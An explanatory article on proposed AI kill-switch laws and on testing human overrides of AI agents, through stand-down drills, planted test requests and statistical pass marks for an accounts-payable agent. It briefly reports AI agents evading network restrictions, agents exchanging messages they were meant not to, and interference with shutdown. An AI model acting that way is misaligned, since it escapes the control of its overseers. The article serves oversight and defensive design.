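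After a serious incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order the company to take any of these steps, in proportion to the danger. Qualifying incidents include ten deaths, $100 million in damage, or a model's interference with a lawful instruction to shut it down. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied, and the department would verify its compliance. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in effect in the meantime. Defying an emergency order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

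The bill excludes incidents that occur during structured testing, which is a gap because the break-in at Hugging Face began in a test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points this out, and adds that the bill covers models offered to others, while the model involved was one OpenAI had not released. The department can also use the emergency power only after it finds that an incident has occurred. The power is meant for a model that is dangerous wherever it runs, and an order that requires consultation with the Commerce Department and the intelligence director will come far too late for a single wrong payment.

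Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave the switch with the developers, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). In September, Senator Rand Paul objected that an open-ended requirement could apply to search engines and the software doctors use to check prescriptions. The cost and revenue thresholds in Lieu's bill limit that problem, but a medical product built on a covered model would still stop working if the model did.

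Another federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The Stop Rogue AI Act, which its sponsors announced in September, is closer to the clerk's situation. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidelines on how organisations should track their agents and monitor what they do.

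California has taken a further formal step. On September 18, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on AI oversight. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) reports that the order didn't require a kill switch but asked for recommendations by November 16. Two years earlier, Newsom had vetoed a bill that would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down fully. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) adds that the panel's experts had to consider whether a switch was technically feasible and whether an independent party could keep verifying that it worked.

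The recommendations came out on November 18. They would require developers of large systems to show that they can shut their models down, and would let the state order an immediate shutdown. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the state's power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. The company would therefore act first, with the state as a backup, which seems sensible because the company knows its own systems better. The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature passes them, and members can introduce bills from December 7.

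| Measure | Who could stop what | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Trained staff could stop a high-risk system they oversee | Law, but applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security could order a large company to slow or shut down a model | In a House committee since July |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Developers could shut down their own advanced models | Blocked from fast passage on September 16, with no later action reported |
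| FRONTIER Act | The commerce secretary could suspend development | One of its two lead sponsors is rewriting it |
| California's executive order | Nobody yet | Recommendations published, no law |

Lieu wants his bill passed before the current Congress ends on January 3, after which any unpassed federal bill has to start again. The bills' prospects could improve in the next Congress, since Democrats won both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), and Lieu joins the House leadership. Republican Representative Brett Guthrie also backed a required kill switch in October, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. The article adds that Oregon's governor had ordered the state to consider one when it buys certain AI systems.

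A shutdown order would affect the clerk, even though none of the shutdown powers would let her hold a payment and her right to hold one wouldn't help a regulator facing a dangerous model. If the government halted the model at 9:55, the agent might stop with half the payment file prepared. The Kill Switch Act would have the department consider moving dependent work to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. Moving the work would help here, but if the clerk had ordered the stop, it would let the work continue against her order, so the company's harness has to record who stopped the agent.

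### What securities trading learned

Stock trading had fast automated agents, strict deadlines and irreversible mistakes long before offices did. Its rules combine automatic limits, a way to stop the agents, and named people who are responsible for them.

In the United States, Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers with direct access to a market to have controls that block an order before it is sent if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or if it appears to be an error, such as a duplicate. With narrow exceptions, these controls must be under the broker's direct and exclusive control, so the broker can't simply rely on a customer's software. The broker's chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

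Few companies that run AI agents could today meet the standard that an EU rule has set for algorithmic trading firms since January 2018. These firms must have a "kill functionality" that lets them immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders at every venue. They must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Compliance staff must either have access to the kill functionality or be able to contact someone who does at all times. Both the trader in charge and an independent risk function must monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of an event.

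The loss at Knight Capital, an American broker, shows why the limits come first. The SEC's 2013 order against the firm gives this sequence:

| When | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 2003 | Knight stops using an old order-routing function but leaves its code on the servers |
| From July 27, 2012 | A technician installs new code on seven of eight servers, and nobody checks the work |
| August 1, 8:01 a.m. | An internal system begins emailing staff about an error that names the old function. It sends 97 emails before the market opens |
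| 9:30 a.m. | The market opens, and the eighth server runs the old function, which keeps sending orders after customers' orders are filled |
| Over the next 45 minutes | Staff look for the cause while trading continues. They remove the new code from the seven good servers, which makes those run the old function too |
| By the end | Knight has made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks and will lose more than $460 million |

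Knight lost about $10 million a minute. Staff had an hour and a half of warning by email, but Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and people generally didn't read them. The firm also had no procedures for an incident like this, so the engineers tried to repair a system that someone should have disconnected. They could see a problem but didn't know enough to interpret it, and their intervention made it worse.

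A European-style kill function would have helped only if someone had used it early, because it cancels orders that are still waiting and can't undo completed trades. An automatic limit would have been much faster. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions collected, but no automated control enforced it. By the end, the positions totalled about $6.65 billion. At their average rate of growth, they would have reached an enforced limit in about a second.

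The SEC fined Knight $12 million. In its order, it blamed the firm for having no second check of the installation and no adequate controls on what its system could send, rather than blaming the technician, who was the person closest to the error and would have been an easy target.

The accounts-payable agent can have a similar limit. In the earlier example it pays about $214,000 on an ordinary day, so the harness could refuse payments beyond $300,000 a day unless the cap is raised. The finance director would sign off on the cap each year, and the clerk could still stop the agent well below it. Raising the cap for an unusually large bill should take two people, because one person in a hurry might raise it for a false invoice.

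## Testing the override

Nothing enforced Knight Capital's $2 million limit when the firm needed it. A company can find such gaps earlier by testing its override before an agent handles real money and regularly afterwards.

### Mechanism, judgment and containment

An override can fail in three ways, and each needs its own test.

| Test | What it has to establish | How the $60,000 payment could fail it |
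| --- | --- | --- |
| Mechanism | The control works when someone uses it | The clerk refuses the new account, but the harness saves it anyway |
| Judgment | The operator notices the problem and picks the right control | She approves the new account without phoning the supplier |
| Containment | Using the control limits the harm | She stops the agent, but the bank already has the order |

The override prevents harm only when the operator catches the bad action, the control works and the harm is still avoidable, so the rates multiply. If the clerk catches 80% of bad payments, the control works 95% of the time and the harm is still avoidable in 90% of those cases, the override prevents 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.9, or about 68%, of the harm. If the control always works and the harm is always avoidable, but the operator refuses 13.6% of bad requests, as Anthropic's testers did, the override prevents 13.6%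 of the harm.

A perfect score on one test can easily be mistaken for a score on another, as a study of robots shows. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) built software that checks a robot's actions before and during execution, and tested it on a simulated arm with a mobile base. In one experiment, the robot requested medium- and high-risk actions in a space it shared with people. The software blocked every request that lacked human approval. When the researchers removed the override interface, every unapproved request went ahead.

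This experiment had no human participants, and the simulation drew the approvals at random. Qin and colleagues state that they were testing the gate and leave human judgment to a later user study. The 100% result would not change if an operator approved every request without reading it, because the gate would have no unapproved requests to block.

The same software did much worse on containment. Rollback succeeded 53.3% of the time, partly because some of the robot's actions had no earlier state to return to. The software also missed 38.7% of the violations that arose while an action was running.

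Confirmation messages can hide the same gap. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers who build on its models, describes an alert field that reads "true" once OpenAI has registered a safety block. The guide warns that this doesn't confirm that execution stopped or that anything was reversed. It also notes that setting up the alerts doesn't turn on automatic stopping, so a developer could receive every alert while the agent keeps running.

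Automatic stops need testing too, and testing only the alert isn't enough. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent in training got around its network restrictions and queried an outside chatbot. In *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, Kahn (2026) describes this as the first unauthorised internet access OpenAI had reported since announcing security improvements in August. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, the alert went off but the automatic stop didn't trigger, and staff ended the run by hand two and a half hours after the alert.

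### A stand-down drill

Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a "stand-down drill", which checks that an agent told to stop has stopped acting and can no longer reach any system. It also recommends withholding system access from agents until the organisation is sure they will stop, and running the drill on agents working as a team. At Hugging Face, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had been exchanging messages, which a test of one agent could not have revealed. In an accounts office, the more likely problem is that when one agent stops, a second may treat its unfinished invoices as abandoned and pay them.

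For the accounts-payable agent, a drill could go like this:

1. Choose a busy time when a delay does little harm, such as 2:00 p.m., with at least three agents doing real work. Tell the payments desk and appoint an observer other than the operator.
2. Start some harmless jobs that would be easy to spot if they survived: a script that writes a line to a file every second, a helper agent that reads old invoices, and a scheduled job that creates a dummy record at 2:15.
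3. Hand the operator on duty a realistic reason to stop the agents, such as a supplier's complaint, and start the clock. She uses the ordinary control without help.
4. Try the agents' credentials on every system they use, including access tokens issued before the stop.
5. List the running processes on the servers themselves, because the harness's own list may leave out whatever it has lost track of.
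6. Search the job scheduler, then wait until after 2:15 to see whether the dummy record appears.
7. Search the bank's and the email server's records for anything the agents did after the order.
8. Restore service in stages.

All these checks use evidence from other systems rather than the agent's own account of whether it stopped. Zhu and Cai likewise argue that verification in general should compare the observed state with what the user wanted instead of asking the model whether it succeeded.

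The observer times each stage. These are the results of an imagined drill:

| Event | Clock | Time since the order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The operator reads the complaint | 2:00:00 | |
| She presses the stop | 2:00:25 | 0 |
| The last running script ends | 2:00:33 | 8 seconds |
| The bank and email server refuse the agents' logins | 2:00:34 | 9 seconds |
| A supplier's website stops accepting an old token | 2:11:25 | 11 minutes |
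| The dummy record is still absent | 2:16:00 | About 16 minutes |
| All three agents are back at work | 2:52:00 | About 52 minutes |

Anything that held the old token could have used the supplier's website for another 11 minutes, even though the operator's screen would have shown a nine-second stop. The company would learn this only because someone tried the token.

Restoring service is part of the drill because a careless restart can do more damage than the stop prevented. Eurasia Review's *The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again?* uses the example of the Microsoft 365 outage of November 12–13, 2026, which did not involve AI agents. When Microsoft began restoring service, the city council in Hamilton, New Zealand, kept its online payments and applications closed over the weekend. It checked them, reopened them one by one and had them all running by the afternoon of November 16. The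 main risk the article identifies for agents is a blind retry that duplicates an order. It proposes letting agents prepare work after an outage but not carry out high-impact actions until a person has confirmed what already happened.

After the 2:00 drill, the clerk would compare the bank's list of orders with the invoices before any payments resume. The agent can be allowed to read and draft first, then to edit, and then to send messages and make payments. Someone should also log that the stop was a drill.

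### Planted test actions

A drill gives the operator a reason to stop, so it can't show whether she would have noticed the problem herself. To test that, the harness can occasionally show her a request she should refuse and record what she does. The approval button on such a request isn't connected to anything, so approving it by mistake does no harm.

Airports have done this for decades. Threat image projection adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to a real bag's X-ray image, and many airports use it to measure how well security officers detect threats, according to Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues. The idea is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace it to at least 1964, when the psychologist Donald Broadbent discussed it for people who monitor radar. The UK regulates the use of threat image projection for cabin baggage, and QinetiQ has supported that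 work for more than 20 years, according to its *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*.

Planted images can reveal a decline that ordinary records don't show. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss security research centre, describes a study of screeners at airport checkpoints. When the workload was high, the share of planted items they detected fell by 2% in the first ten minutes, then faster as the shift went on. Real threats are too rare to show a change that small. QinetiQ also claims that planted images improve motivation and vigilance. It sells the service, but the claim is plausible, since people miss fewer targets when targets are more common, and screeners otherwise get almost no feedback on what they miss.

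Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that some of the images planted to test airport screeners look artificial, which may undermine the test. In an office, the clerk might learn to recognise planted requests because they have no source email or always arrive on the hour. Her score would then rise without her getting any better at spotting fraud.

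*Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends pooling data until the sample is large enough, using a large library of items that represent the real threats, and allowing for how hard each item is to see. The clerk's library should include new bank accounts, duplicate invoices, amounts ten times too large and approvals with an unexpected side effect. Scores from a month of obvious duplicates would not be comparable with scores from a month of subtle account changes.

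One planted request a week is a reasonable start. The clerk sees about 50 real tier-4 requests a week, so roughly 2% of the requests she sees would be planted, while earlier examples assumed that 0.1% were wrong. The higher rate may make her more alert than she would be without tests. Her score is still a fair estimate of her everyday performance while the tests continue, but it would no longer apply if the company stopped them.

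The company should tell operators that it plants requests, roughly how often, and what it does with the results, but not when the next one will come. An operator who discovers secret tests has good reason to distrust the system, and she may start to dismiss odd requests as probably fake. Staff should treat every suspicious request as real. The harness should reveal a test as soon as the clerk decides, before she phones a supplier about a change it never requested. If she approved the request, the harness should show her the detail that marked it as suspicious. If several clerks miss the same kind of request, the notice probably needs rewriting. Punishing individual misses would mainly teach people to refuse anything unusual. A clerk who refuses everything scores 100% on the tests, so the company also has to track how many legitimate requests each clerk refuses.

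### What to measure

Drills, planted requests and ordinary records supply five measures:

- time to stop = when the last activity or access ends − when the operator orders the stop
- actions after the stop order = agent actions that take effect during that time
- share of planted actions caught = planted actions refused ÷ planted actions answered
- share of unnecessary stops = stops with no real problem behind them ÷ all stops
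- share of reversals completed = reversals confirmed in the affected system ÷ reversals ordered

The time to stop is best reported as a worst case. If nine drills take 9 seconds each and one takes 11 minutes, the average is 74 seconds, which isn't close to any of the actual times. The time to stop doesn't include the time the operator takes to notice the problem and decide to act.

Planted requests that nobody answers should be counted separately, because they are a staffing problem and the harness holds the action anyway. The denominator of the reversal rate should include reversals that turn out to be impossible. Otherwise, a company could report 100% by counting only the changes it was able to undo.

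### How many tests are enough

If a drill fails with probability p, the chance that n drills in a row succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that remains plausible after n successes is the one that would produce such a run only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, used earlier to put an upper limit on an agent's error rate. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 60 drills without a failure, the company can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 5%. The last column below assumes that the company needs a real stop four times a year and that the failure rate is at its 95% upper limit.

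| Drills, none failed | Failure rate could be as high as | Real stops that would fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 39% | Three every two years |
| 20 | 14% | One every two years |
| 60 | 5% | One every five years |
| 300 | 1% | One every 25 years |

The 39% and 14% come from the exact equation because the rule is a poor approximation for very small numbers of drills. A single failure in 60 drills raises the limit to about 8%. If the company repairs the fault, it has to start a new count for the repaired system and can't just drop the failed drill from the old one.

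The calculation assumes that the drills are independent and resemble a real emergency. Sixty drills on quiet afternoons are weak evidence that a stop would work during the 10:00 payment run. Stopping 20 agents at once doesn't count as 20 independent drills, because the agents share one stop service and the stops would probably fail together.

Sixty live drills at one a month would take five years. A company can run 60 in a night on a copy of the system, including some in the middle of a simulated payment run, but these can't test whether the real bank refuses the real login, so they have to be counted separately from live drills. A company might manage six live drills before launch. Even if all six succeed, the failure rate could still be 39%, which is another reason to keep a separate way to cut off the bank login.

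The company has to decide what share of planted requests a clerk must catch. A clerk who reviews ten tier-4 requests a day sees about 2,500 a year. If one in 1,000 is wrong, that is about five wrong requests every two years, and a company that can accept one wrong approval in that time needs the clerk to catch 80% of them. Catching 24 of 30 planted requests wouldn't show that the clerk meets this rate, because someone with a true rate of 65% or 70% could do as well. Catching 28 would, because someone with a true rate of 80% does that well only about 4% of the time. At one planted request a week, a test of 30 takes seven months. Ten clerks could finish it in three weeks, but the result would be an average for the group, which could look good even if one clerk missed most of hers.

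### Signs that an override is decaying

An override that passed every test can stop working months later, even if nobody has changed it. The following warning signs are easy to monitor between tests.

Clerks can start approving notices faster than anyone could read them. The notice about Harlow Packaging has roughly 140 words, which takes about 35 seconds to read at ordinary speed. An experienced clerk can skip the parts that never change, so a 15-second review might be genuine, but a four-second one can't be. A bank change approved with no phone call on record is an even clearer sign that the clerk isn't reviewing properly.

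If nobody has used the stop button in six months, the agent may be working well, or people may have forgotten where the button is. Asking an operator to point to it, and timing her, takes a minute and shows whether she remembers.

The clerk's own login for cancelling payments may have expired, or the registered contact at the bank may have left. An agent's old credentials may also still work after everyone believes they are gone. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, suggests picking a service account (a login that software uses) at random and timing how long it takes to find out what it has done in the last 90 days and what it can reach. SANS also asks when the organisation last replaced every credential "for real rather than on paper".

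Standing permissions tend to accumulate because each one saves time and nobody gains time by removing one. The number of permissions matters less than how many actions they cover. If they covered five of the 50 daily tier-3 actions in January and cover 30 in June, the clerk has lost most of her chances to object, although nobody decided to take those chances away.

### An acceptance checklist for the accounts-payable agent

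The pass marks below follow from this example's assumptions, so another company would need to recalculate them.

| Measure | Pass mark | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time to stop | 10 seconds at the bank and 15 minutes elsewhere, in every drill | Payments are the hardest actions to undo; other systems may have to wait for a 15-minute token to expire |
| Actions after the stop order | No new tier-3 or tier-4 action | The harness checks for a stop before every tool call, so even one means that a check is missing |
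| Drills | 60 on a copy and 6 live, with no failures | The copy limits the software's failure rate to about 5%; the live drills test the real logins |
| Restart | No invoice paid twice or lost | A duplicate could cost more than the problem that led to the stop |
| Planted actions caught | 28 of 30 | This supports a true rate of at least 80%, or one wrong approval every two years |
| Unnecessary stops | More than none but under 95%, over 20 stops | Nineteen needless stops cost $3,800 and one useful stop saves $30,000; a share of zero suggests that operators wait until they are certain |
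| Reversals of tier-2 edits | 60 of 60, across every type of edit | Tier 2 contains only what the operator can undo alone, so any type that fails moves to tier 3 |
| Requests to cancel a payment | Reach the bank within 5 minutes, tested with $1 between the company's own accounts | The bank decides whether to cancel, but the company controls how soon it asks |

The agent has to start work before all the tests are finished, because 20 real stops and 30 planted requests take months to collect. It can begin with reads, drafts and edits once it passes the drills and the edit reversals, and add small payments after the cancellation test. Until the clerk reaches 28 of 30 on the planted requests, a second person should also approve each tier-4 action. A new model, a change to the harness or a new bank connection restarts the drill count, and a redesigned notice restarts the count of planted requests.
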